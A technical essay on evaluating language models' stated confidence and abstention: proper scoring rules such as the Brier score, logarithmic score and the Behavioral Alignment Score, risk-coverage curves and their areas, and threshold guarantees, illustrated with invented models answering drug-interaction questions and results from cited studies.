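Neither score includes an option to abstain, but each can be built from decisions about whether to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong one scores −t and abstaining scores 0, and the system answers whenever s is at least t. For a single threshold, this scoring rule is proper, since a model that reports s = p makes the system answer exactly when the expected score from answering is at least 0. It is not strictly proper, because different reports can lead to the same decision. With t = 0.75, for example, confidences of 0.76 and 0.99 both lead to an answer and get the same score.

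Averaging over thresholds removes this bluntness. A model with confidence s answers for every t from 0 up to s and abstains above that. If all thresholds count evenly, its average payoff is

right answer: ∫₀ˢ (1 − t) dt = ½ − ½(1 − s)²
wrong answer: −∫₀ˢ t dt = −½s².

Both lines include minus half the squared error, and a right answer also earns a fixed ½. The average payoff over a set of questions is therefore (accuracy − Brier score) / 2, which is 0.216 for A, 0.180 for B and 0.103 for C. Models that give the same answers have the same accuracy, so the Brier score and this payoff rank them in the same order.

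Other weights on t give other scores. The general result comes from Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), and Levinstein explains it step by step. In his first example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella loses 4 points for going without it in the rain, 1 for carrying it in the rain, 2 for carrying it on a dry day, and nothing for leaving it at home on a dry day. This person should take it when the chance of rain is above 2/5. Any choice between two actions reduces in this way to a threshold and an amount at stake. Someone who doesn't yet know which choices they will face can average over them, giving each threshold a weight. This average is always a proper score, and it is strictly proper if no range of thresholds has zero weight. Conversely, every proper score corresponds to some set of weights, again apart from technical exceptions.

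The logarithmic score corresponds to the weight 1/(t(1 − t)). To see this we have to count losses instead of payoffs, because with this weight the total payoff of a right answer is infinite. Compare the system with one that knows which answers are right. On a right answer it misses 1 − t at every threshold above s, and on a wrong answer it loses t at every threshold up to s. The weighted totals are

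right answer: ∫ₛ¹ (1/t) dt = −ln s
wrong answer: ∫₀ˢ 1/(1 − t) dt = −ln(1 − s).

Choosing a score therefore means choosing which stakes matter. Levinstein gives the example of the chance that his house will burn down this year. He would pay much more for insurance if the chance were 1 in 100 than if it were 1 in 10,000, so a score for that belief should be sensitive to differences between small probabilities. But he would act the same way at 1 in a million as at 1 in 10 million, and the logarithmic score still distinguishes between them.

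### The Behavioral Alignment Score

Wu and colleagues built the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) directly from the choice between answering and abstaining. They use the units of the payoff rule, in which a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses L = t/(1 − t), and they average evenly over t. Since those payoffs are 1/(1 − t) times the ones above, this amounts to a weight of 1/(1 − t). The model again answers for every t up to s, so it earns

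right answer: ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s
wrong answer: −∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

The expected score is ps + (1 − p)(s + ln(1 − s)), which simplifies to s + (1 − p)ln(1 − s). Its slope, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above it, so s = p is the only maximum. If p = 1, the score keeps rising as s approaches 1.

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0 abstains at every threshold above 0 and scores 0. An honest model scores p + (1 − p)ln(1 − p) on average, which is never negative. A clearly negative BAS on a large test therefore means that users spread evenly over the thresholds would do better to ignore the model than to act on its stated confidence.

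| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | BAS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.168 | 0.503 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.394 | 1.982 | −0.99 |

All three scores give the same ranking. A loses most on question 4, where its wrong answer at 0.85 confidence scores 0.85 + ln 0.15, or −1.05. C loses between 3.6 and 4.5 points on each of its four errors, far more than it gains from its six right answers. Yet with even weights and penalties of at most 1 point, C averaged 0.103 and seemed better than abstaining.

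That contrast comes from how each score scales the stakes. In Levinstein's account, the weight on a threshold is the chance of facing it multiplied by the amount at stake there. The Brier score fits users whose thresholds are equally likely and whose gain from a right answer and loss from a wrong one always add up to the same total. BAS fits users for whom a right answer is always worth 1 and the harm from a wrong one grows with the threshold. BAS seems the more natural choice for advice that is about equally useful when right but varies widely in the harm it does when wrong.

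### Does BAS suit high stakes better than the logarithmic score?

Wu and colleagues argue that the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence symmetrically, whereas BAS prioritizes avoiding overconfident errors. We can check this claim directly using the weights.

| Score | Weight on t | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Brier score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
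| Logarithmic | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| BAS | 1/(1 − t) | 1.1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

At high thresholds, the logarithmic score and BAS are almost the same. The logarithmic weight is the BAS weight plus 1/t, so it is always larger, and BAS is slightly more lenient toward confident errors. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.95 and a model reports 0.99. The expected penalty, relative to an honest report, is 0.041 under the logarithmic score and 0.040 under BAS. Reporting 0.91, which is too low by the same amount, brings a penalty of about 0.011 under either. In the range that matters for high-stakes advice, the logarithmic score is therefore as lopsided against overconfidence as BAS.

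The two scores also differ at low probabilities. If the true chance is 0.05 and the model reports 0.01, the logarithmic score's penalty is again 0.041, but the BAS penalty is only 0.0008. Hardly anyone asking about drug interactions would act on an answer with a 5% chance of being right, so there is little reason for a score for that use to distinguish 5% from 1%. Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions, one answered correctly and one incorrectly. A model that gives both answers 0.999 and another that gives both 0.001 have the same logarithmic score, about 3.45, and the same Brier score. BAS gives the first model −2.45 and the second about 0, which is closer to how a cautious user would fare with each. In their tests of language models, though, BAS and the logarithmic score were highly correlated, because the models were overconfident far more often than underconfident.

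BAS can also miss a high-stakes failure. In the previous section's 1,000-question example, half of the model's 20 answers at 0.99 confidence are wrong, so a user with L = 99 loses a total of 980 points on them. The model's BAS is still 0.203, only 0.029 below what it would be if the model had given those answers a confidence of 0.50, which matches their accuracy. The same overconfidence worsens the logarithmic score by slightly more, 0.032. BAS weights all thresholds equally, and only 1% of the threshold range lies above 0.99, so the users with the most to lose have little influence on the total.

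Changing the weights fixes this. Wu and colleagues define a weighted BAS that allows any positive weight w(t) that integrates to 1. The slope of its expected value is w(s)(p − s)/(1 − s), so a model still maximizes its expected score by reporting its true belief, s = p. With their weight of 2t, the score of the 1,000-question model falls to 0.052, and with 3t² it falls to −0.023, low enough to reveal the problem. An evaluator who knows that L is 99 can more simply compute the payoff at t = 0.99.

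In practice, BAS and the logarithmic score both depend on a cap on stated confidence. Language models sometimes state 100% confidence, and without a cap, one wrong answer at that confidence would make the average infinitely bad. Wu and colleagues therefore replace any confidence above 0.9999 with 0.9999, so a wrong answer given at 100% loses 8.2 points. With a cap of 0.999999, it would lose 12.8. If a model often makes such errors, its score depends as much on the evaluator's cap as on the model. Evaluators should therefore report the cap with any score they publish.

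### Knowledge and self-knowledge in one number

These scores need a probability for every answer, so evaluators must get a number in place of a phrase like "probably fine", and that number depends on how they obtain it. Asking for three candidate answers, which lowered the ECE on SimpleQA, also raised Llama 3.3's BAS there from −2.97 to −0.25. A proper score therefore depends on both the model and the method of questioning it.

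The scores also combine a model's accuracy with how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. B gets 60% of its answers right, but its confidence doesn't distinguish them from the wrong ones, and its BAS is 0.23. A model that got only 23% right would have about the same BAS if it gave those answers a confidence close to 1 and the rest 0. A pharmacist might find this second model useful for the few questions it can answer but have no use for B. The split into miscalibration and resolution helps to tell such models apart, as long as the evaluator also reports accuracy.

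The Brier score can favor a less accurate model. Suppose model D gets one of the ten drug questions right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.10. Its Brier score is 0.09, better than A's 0.168, because failure is easy to predict when a model nearly always fails. D also does better on the logarithmic score. The average payoff favors A because it includes accuracy, which drops out of the comparison only when models give the same answers. With even weights, D's average payoff is 0.005, against A's 0.216, and D's BAS is also about 0.005. This difference is a better argument for BAS than the one about asymmetry, because the user is choosing between whole models. The same weakness matters in training, where a reward based on the Brier score alone would give the full reward to a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

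Forecasters adjust for the difficulty of the questions with a skill score, which is the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. With B as the reference, A's Brier skill score is 1 − 0.168/0.240, or 0.30. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

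### Scoring only the questions a model chose to answer

A proper score encourages honesty about a fixed set of questions, but a model that can abstain can also improve its average by changing the set. An honest answer has an expected Brier score (where lower is better) of p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so a model can lower its average by abstaining whenever it is unsure. On all ten questions, A scores 0.168, but it scores 0.004 on the three it answers when L = 9, although its knowledge and stated confidence are the same.

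Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases, since some sets are easier to predict than others. When models can abstain, each one determines which cases it is scored on, and a model that abstains on everything has no score. Ravikumar points out that in the SimpleQA results for 2024 models, the share of questions not attempted ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%, and that a model that answers only when confident will look better calibrated for that reason alone.

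The Brier score also has no obvious value for an abstention. Treating an abstention as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would give it a score of 0, the best possible, so a model that always abstained would rank first. BAS handles this better, because an abstention scores 0 by construction and an answer with honestly reported confidence scores at least 0 on average.

Ravikumar's remedy is to publish the proper score on the answered questions beside the payoff and the abstention rate, and to compare scores strictly only between models that answer the same share of questions. For the three models at L = 9, such a report would look like this:

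| Model | Abstention rate | Payoff per question | Brier score on answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.3 | 0.004 |
| B | 100% | 0 | none |
| C | 0% | −3.0 | 0.394 |

The payoff is needed even when models are compared at the same coverage. If A and C each kept only their three most confident answers, and all of these were right, C would have the better Brier score because it is closer to certain about everything, and its overconfidence would show only in the payoff.

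If an evaluator can ask for an answer and a confidence on every question, as Wu and colleagues did, a cleaner solution is to apply the threshold afterward, so that the model cannot choose which questions count. This tests the confidence scores but not whether the model would have abstained unprompted, so it cannot replace the abstention rate for a chatbot that decides for itself when to say it does not know.

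## Risk-coverage curves: how errors fall as the model answers less

An evaluator who has the model's answer and confidence for every question can set the confidence threshold for answering at any level afterward. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers at that threshold, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. To draw it, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, accepts them one at a time, and records coverage and selective risk after each.

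For model A, the ten drug questions give these points:

| Answers accepted | Lowest confidence accepted | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.85 | wrong | 40% | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | 50% | 1/5 |
| 6 | 0.70 | right | 60% | 1/6 |
| 7 | 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 2/7 |
| 8 | 0.55 | right | 80% | 1/4 |
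| 9 | 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

The curve rises sharply at each error and falls slightly at each correct answer, ending at the model's overall error rate of 40%. Model B gives every answer the same confidence, so its curve is a single point at 100% coverage and 40% risk.

On larger tests the curve is smoother. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots one for a program that sorts 10,000 images into 100 classes. The program is wrong on about 29% of all the images but only about 6% of the half it is most confident about. Language models can show a similar pattern. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Accuracy differed only modestly between models, while withholding the least confident answers cut the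 error rate substantially.

### Reducing the curve to one number

Geifman and colleagues proposed summarizing the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. With n answers, the AURC is the mean of the n selective risks. For A, the ten risks add up to 1.886, so the AURC is 0.189.

AURC can depend on the order of answers with tied confidences, so a rule for ordering them is needed. If a program leaves B's tied answers in the order of the question list, B gets the same AURC as A. If it reverses the list, B gets 0.643. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), a study of image classifiers, averages over all possible orders within a tie, which would give B a risk of 0.4 at every coverage and an AURC of 0.4.

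The way the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is calculated can change a published finding. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) re-examined a report that a yes-or-no flag, computed from a model's reasoning, had a better AURC than all the simple alternatives. The flag accepted 221 of 300 problems but didn't rank the problems within the accepted and rejected groups. The original report didn't make clear whether it measured the area under the whole curve or only up to the flag's coverage of 73.7%. In the reproduction on math problems, the flag had the better AURC for a Qwen model with either method, but for a Llama model only when the area stopped at 73.7%.

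The AURC depends on how many answers are wrong as well as on how the model ranks its answers. Even a perfect ranking, with every right answer above every wrong one, has an AURC above zero if there are wrong answers, because they are included once the right ones run out. With six right and four wrong, the lowest possible AURC is (1/7 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10)/10, or 0.113. Geifman and colleagues subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is 0.076 for A.

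Excess AURC is a model's AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at its accuracy. It was intended to allow comparisons across problems, but it still varies with accuracy. A model with accuracy a that ranks its answers at random has an AURC of 1 − a. On a large test, the minimum is 1 − a + a ln a, so the excess is −a ln a. That is 0.31 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.05 for one that is right 95% of the time, although both rank their answers at random.

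AUROC measures only the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A has six right and four wrong answers, which make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer to question 4 has three right answers above it, the one to question 7 has five, and those to questions 9 and 10 each have all six. So 20 pairs are in the correct order, and A's AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. B's is 0.5, the same as for a random ranking.

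An evaluator who knows roughly what share of questions the system must answer can compare risk at that coverage instead of comparing areas. At 50% coverage, A's risk is 1/5 and B's is 2/5. This measure is easy to explain to a user, but on a small test it can change a lot with a small change in coverage, as when A's risk rises from zero at 30% coverage to 1/4 at 40%. The area averages out some of that noise by including coverages nobody will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can therefore have the better area and still perform worse at the coverage that will be used. A method that does well at 50% to 70% coverage may do worse than another at 80%, as happened in one of the study's experiments.

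### Do a few confident errors count too much?

With ten answers, an error in the most confident one raises every point on the curve and adds 0.293 to the AURC. An error in the least confident one raises only the last point and adds 0.010. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives confident errors far too much weight, so a model can improve in both accuracy and ranking and still get a worse AURC.

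Two more invented models show how:

| Model | Answers, from most to least confident | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 wrong, 6 right, 3 wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.358 |
| F | 3 right, 3 wrong, 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 right | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.313 |

E is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but F has the lower AURC. E's first answer alone accounts for 0.293 of E's AURC of 0.358.

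Traub and colleagues found a real case among image classifiers in which AURC favored one method although another had higher accuracy and better ranking on 10,000 test images. The more accurate method made 446 errors, and a few of the most confident ones were enough to give it the worse AURC. Many of the images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may also magnify the effect of labeling mistakes.

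Their alternative keeps the coverage axis but counts accepted errors as a share of all questions instead of accepted ones. They call this share the generalized risk, and the area under its curve the AUGRC. It has a simple formula, which follows from drawing two answers at random. Let the first one set the cut-off, so that the system accepts everything at least as confident. The AUGRC is the chance that the second answer is wrong and gets accepted. There are two ways for that to happen:

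- Both answers are wrong, with probability (1 − a)², and the second is the more confident, which is true half the time.
- The first is right and the second wrong, with probability a(1 − a), and the wrong one is the more confident, with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding them gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

The AUGRC is (1/6)(0.24) + 0.08 = 0.12 for A and 0.20 for B. (Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that two answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and more confident than the other, which is right. That probability is twice the AUGRC.) Better accuracy or a better AUROC always lowers the AUGRC, so E, at 0.140, ranks ahead of F, at 0.205. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

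Whether AURC's weighting is a flaw depends on who will use the model. Someone who accepts only the three most confident answers gets no errors from F and one from E, and would be right to prefer F. High-stakes users often set a high threshold, which leaves them only the top of the ranking. The result then depends on a few answers, which may have been graded wrongly. When Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 replies from a language model, 40 that exact matching had marked as errors were correct. They had picked the replies to cover different cases, so this isn't an estimate of the overall rate, but a few such mistakes at the top of the ranking could decide an AURC comparison.

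*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is an error rate in which each error has a weight of −ln q, where q is the share of answers with at least that much confidence. An error in the top 0.1% by confidence therefore counts ten times as much as one in the middle, compared with twice as much under AUGRC, where the weight is 1 − q. The paper also shows that the usual estimate, the mean of the n points, is biased on small samples but approaches the true area as n grows. A second estimator in the paper always gives a lower value, which for A is 0.176 instead of 0.189.

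AUGRC also depends on how it is estimated. The mean of A's ten generalized risks is 0.14, but the formula gives 0.12. Joining the points with straight lines, starting from zero, as Kuboyama (2026) does in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, matches the formula. The choice of method can change which of two models scores better, so evaluators should state which one they used.

Kuboyama mainly asks how many answers someone must grade to find the better model. If two models give the same answer to a question, grading it cannot affect which is more accurate, but it can affect which has the better AUGRC, since one model may have been more confident. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, grading only the items on which the classifiers disagreed always settled which was more accurate but never which had the better AUGRC. To compare AUGRC, even an evaluator who already knew which items to grade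 would have needed to grade 56% to 57% of the items on average. When a pharmacist or a lawyer does the grading, comparing confidence scores therefore costs much more than comparing accuracy.

Neither area accounts for how serious an error is, so a wrong dose counts the same as a wrong date. *UtilityBench* (2026) proposes UtilityAUC, an area that does.

### Choosing a point on the curve

Model C ranks the answers in the same order as A, so the two models have the same curve, AURC, AUROC and AUGRC. Yet at a threshold of 0.90, A answers three questions and C answers all ten. The curve shows which combinations of risk and coverage are possible, but not which threshold produces each one.

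Under the payoff rule, a model with coverage c that answers a share g of all questions wrongly has an average payoff of (c − g) − Lg, or c − (1 + L)g, per question. Accepting a few more answers raises c by their share of all questions and g by the share that are wrong, so it raises the payoff as long as fewer than 1 in 1 + L of the new answers are wrong, which is an error rate of 1 − t. The rate to compare with 1 − t is therefore the error rate among the next answers to be accepted, rather than selective risk, which is the average over all answers accepted so far.

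Figures from *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) show how much the two can differ. It tests a system that looks up documents before answering, on questions with misleading evidence. The system's accuracy was 52.6% when it answered everything, 62.0% when it answered the most confident 80%, and 78.0% when it answered the most confident half. Per hundred questions, that works out as follows:

| Slice of questions | Right answers in the slice | Accuracy in the slice | Payoff at L = 1 |
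|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident 50 | 39.0 | 78% | +28.0 |
| Next 30 | 10.6 | 35% | −8.8 |
| Least confident 20 | 3.0 | 15% | −14.0 |

With L = 1, the threshold is 0.50. Average accuracy is above 50% even at full coverage, so a user who looked only at the average would have the model answer every question and earn 5.2 points. Stopping at half the questions earns 28 points. Measuring more coverage levels might reveal a better place to stop.

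If confidence is calibrated, answering whenever s is at least t stops at the right point on the curve, so the user doesn't need the curve to find that point. The height of the curve depends on how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

An experiment by Terven and colleagues separates the two effects. They had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was true, taking its relative probability for "True" over "False" as the confidence. The system showed an answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which was 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. Averaged over both tests, it answered 71.0% of the questions, and 35.7% of the answers it showed were wrong. It would have scored better by never answering. The researchers then corrected the confidences using 500 other graded answers. The ranking stayed the same, with an AUROC of 0.779, but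 coverage fell to 20.2%, the error rate fell to 23.0%, and the average payoff became slightly positive. After the correction, only two of the 2,000 answers passed the 0.85 threshold.

To do better, Terven and colleagues had to improve the ranking itself, so they trained a separate copy of the model on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right. This raised the AUROC to 0.852. After the same kind of correction, the system answered more questions than before (30.9%) and got a smaller share of them wrong (14.5%).

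### Models that decide for themselves when to abstain

A chatbot that only says "I don't know" to some questions gives no confidence scores to sort its answers by. It has one coverage and one selective risk, which make a single point instead of a curve, so it has no AURC. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, explain why two such points are hard to compare. One model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors, but the second gives more right answers and might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

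Their solution is to compare error rates at matched coverage. If a trained model answers 73% of the questions, they take another model that has a confidence for every answer and set its threshold so that it also answers 73%.

They also split the difference into two causes. Let r₀ be the error rate of the original model when it answers everything. If a method built on that model has coverage c, its selective risk is

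r₀/c − G₁ − G₂(1 − c)/c.

G₁ is the net number of wrong answers the method corrects, divided by the number of answers given. G₂ is the share of abstentions on questions that the original model would have got wrong. Model A with a threshold of 0.90 has r₀ = 0.4 and c = 0.3. A threshold changes no answers, so G₁ = 0. Four of the seven withheld answers were wrong, so G₂ = 4/7. The formula gives 1.33 − 0 − 1.33 = 0, which is A's risk at that coverage.

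Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, which trains a model by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions fell on questions the original model would have got wrong. When the original model instead abstained whenever the probability it gave its own answer fell below a threshold, the figure was 59.5%. It rose to 84.6% with a better confidence score, semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing when to abstain than a good threshold. Its remaining advantage was that it had learned to answer more questions correctly.

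That suggests training a model only for accuracy and using a threshold to decide when it abstains. The next table compares this approach with three methods that train models to abstain. Each row gives average error rates on answered questions, at the coverage of that row's trained method. The probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is right.

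| Method trained to abstain | Its own error rate | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a threshold to the model they started from. TruthRL was more competitive. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had an error rate 1.5 points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. But that entire lead came from one model, Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5.05 points. On the other two models, TruthRL's error rate was 0.30 points lower on average. The two approaches therefore seem about equal in error rate, at least for small models and short factual questions.

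The clearer advantage of the threshold is that the user can change it. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, in place of the original 0. Under the payoff rule, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the three versions should have differed widely in how often they answered. But in eight of nine settings, their coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points. Adding a threshold after this training can lower a model's coverage but cannot recover the answers it has learned not to give.

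Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The AURC still improved in 28 of 36 cases because the model made fewer errors. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training.

Terven and colleagues also trained their model to abstain, using four variants of reinforcement learning. The best-scoring variant answered 27.6% of the trivia questions with an error rate of 22.1%. Their separately trained judge answered more questions with a lower error rate. However, the training budgets differed, and the variants' results varied too much from run to run to establish which variant was best.

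### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A low point on the curve may be due to luck. Model A's three most confident answers were all correct, but three answers that each had only a 60% chance of being correct would all be correct about one time in five. Someone who wants to promise a maximum error rate needs an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true error rate that remains plausible given the results.

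If the model makes no errors in n independent answers, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This bound comes from setting (1 − b)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no errors when the true error rate is b, to 0.05 and solving for b. Because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about 3/n unless n is small. The table shows how many answers in a row must be right before the bound falls to 1 − t, the error rate at which answering breaks even.

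| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Break-even error rate | Answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 11 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 29 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 1% | 299 |

A single error among the answers raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the last row would need 473 answers. These counts include only accepted answers, so a model that answers 30% of the questions would need about 1,000 graded questions to supply 299. The bound applies to the average over accepted answers. Even when it indicates that a user will not lose points overall, some of the less confident answers may still lose points.

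The bound is valid only for a threshold chosen before looking at the results. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes it more likely that a low error rate is due to luck. The usual correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of thresholds tried. Gogulapati applied it to 315 combinations of confidence score, threshold and sample size. Certifying an error rate of 5% then requires at least 171 accepted answers without an error, compared with 59 when only one rule is tested. With 250 graded images, two of the five confidence scores could not certify 5% at any threshold. With 1,000, the score based on entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, and the model was wrong on only 2.05% of those. This is well below the promised 5% because a guarantee based on so little data needs a wide margin.

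Trying fewer thresholds makes the correction smaller. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, search for a threshold by repeated halving, which takes 13 steps for 5,000 graded images. On a standard set of images in ten classes, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence while accepting 78% of the images. The error rate on separate test images was 0.92%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a procedure that avoids the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of graded answers and checking it once on another.

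Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* that the corrected method works for language models with any confidence score. However, their printed algorithm omits the correction and tests every observed confidence as a possible threshold, so anyone who copies it loses the guarantee.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) use a conformal method to control the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, the same quantity that Traub and colleagues plot. They choose the lowest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the target share, where n is the number of graded questions and k is the number the model answers wrongly at that threshold. With 99 graded questions and a target of 5%, the model can answer up to four wrongly.

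This requires less data than a confidence bound but gives a weaker guarantee. The 5% is an average over all the sets of graded questions that could have been drawn, so the threshold chosen from a particular set may lead to more errors. It is also a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer, so a model that answers one question in ten could meet the target with half of its answers wrong. A person reading an answer wants to know what share of the answers given are wrong.

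Selective risk is harder to control in this way because it can fall as the model answers more. If the target for A is 25%, accepting six answers meets it, accepting seven misses it at 29%, and accepting eight meets it again. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, construct a case in which choosing the lowest threshold that passes on the graded data leads to a risk above the promised limit, even though all the questions come from the same source. They address this by starting from a threshold already certified to be safe by some margin and limiting how much further the search may go. When the margin is small, this method can certify little beyond the starting point.

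A guaranteed error rate can still be high. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives guarantees on both how often the model answers and how often its answers are right, but the best average accuracy it reports over six datasets is 75.0%. At that accuracy, the model's expected score per answer is zero if a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses three.

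All these guarantees assume that future questions resemble the graded ones so closely that nobody could tell from the data which came first. They also assume that the model and its instructions stay the same and that the grading is correct. New drugs, a different group of patients or an updated model can each break one of the first two assumptions without any warning.

A threshold can be far off after such a change. Terven and colleagues applied the judge they had trained and corrected on trivia, unaltered, to 500 questions that people had typed into a search engine. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787. But at a threshold of 0.65, which should keep errors below 35%, 45.7% of the answers it accepted were wrong. At 0.85, which should keep errors below 15%, 33.8% were wrong.

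## Where the measures disagree, and which to trust for what

Models A, B and C give the same ten answers about drug interactions and differ only in their confidence, yet the measures rank them differently.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, five bins | 0.114 | 0 | 0.394 | B, A, C |
| AURC | 0.189 | 0.400 | 0.189 | A and C tie, B |
| Brier score | 0.168 | 0.240 | 0.394 | A, B, C |
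| BAS | 0.34 | 0.23 | −0.99 | A, B, C |
| Payoff at L = 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | A, B and C tie |
| Payoff at L = 3 | 1 | 0 | −6 | A, B, C |
| Payoff at L = 9 | 3 | 0 | −30 | A, B, C |

(B's AURC assumes a random order among its tied answers.)

B has the best ECE but earns less than A at all three penalties, because ECE does not measure whether confidence can identify the bad answers. AURC depends only on how confidence orders the answers, so A and C have the same AURC even though C loses 30 points at L = 9. B and C tie at L = 1, but their scores differ once the threshold passes 0.60 (L = 1.5), because B then abstains while C keeps answering.

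Whether B or C is worse depends on whether anyone can correct their confidence scores. Isotonic regression gives C the same corrected scores as A, raising C's BAS from −0.99 to 0.42, while B stays at 0.23. The 0.42 is too favorable because the correction was fitted to the same ten answers used to score it. ECE, the proper scores and the payoff evaluate confidence as the model states it. AURC and AUROC show how useful that confidence could be after correction, which requires graded answers.

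### Twelve models on three sets of questions

Wu and colleagues' April 2026 benchmark tests the stated confidence of twelve models on SimpleQA, MedQA and AIME, an American mathematics competition. All twelve had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA. On AIME, BAS ranged from −6.52 for Phi-4 to 0.57 for GPT-oss-120B, though the 60 problems are too few for precise figures.

Six of the twelve had these results on SimpleQA:

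| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 0.527 | 0.60 | −0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | 0.490 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 12.0% | 0.585 | 0.77 | −0.66 |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | 0.601 | 0.65 | −0.90 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |

Grok-3 was the most accurate of the twelve models, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the lowest ECE, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best AURC and BAS. GPT-oss-120B came third on BAS but ninth on AURC.

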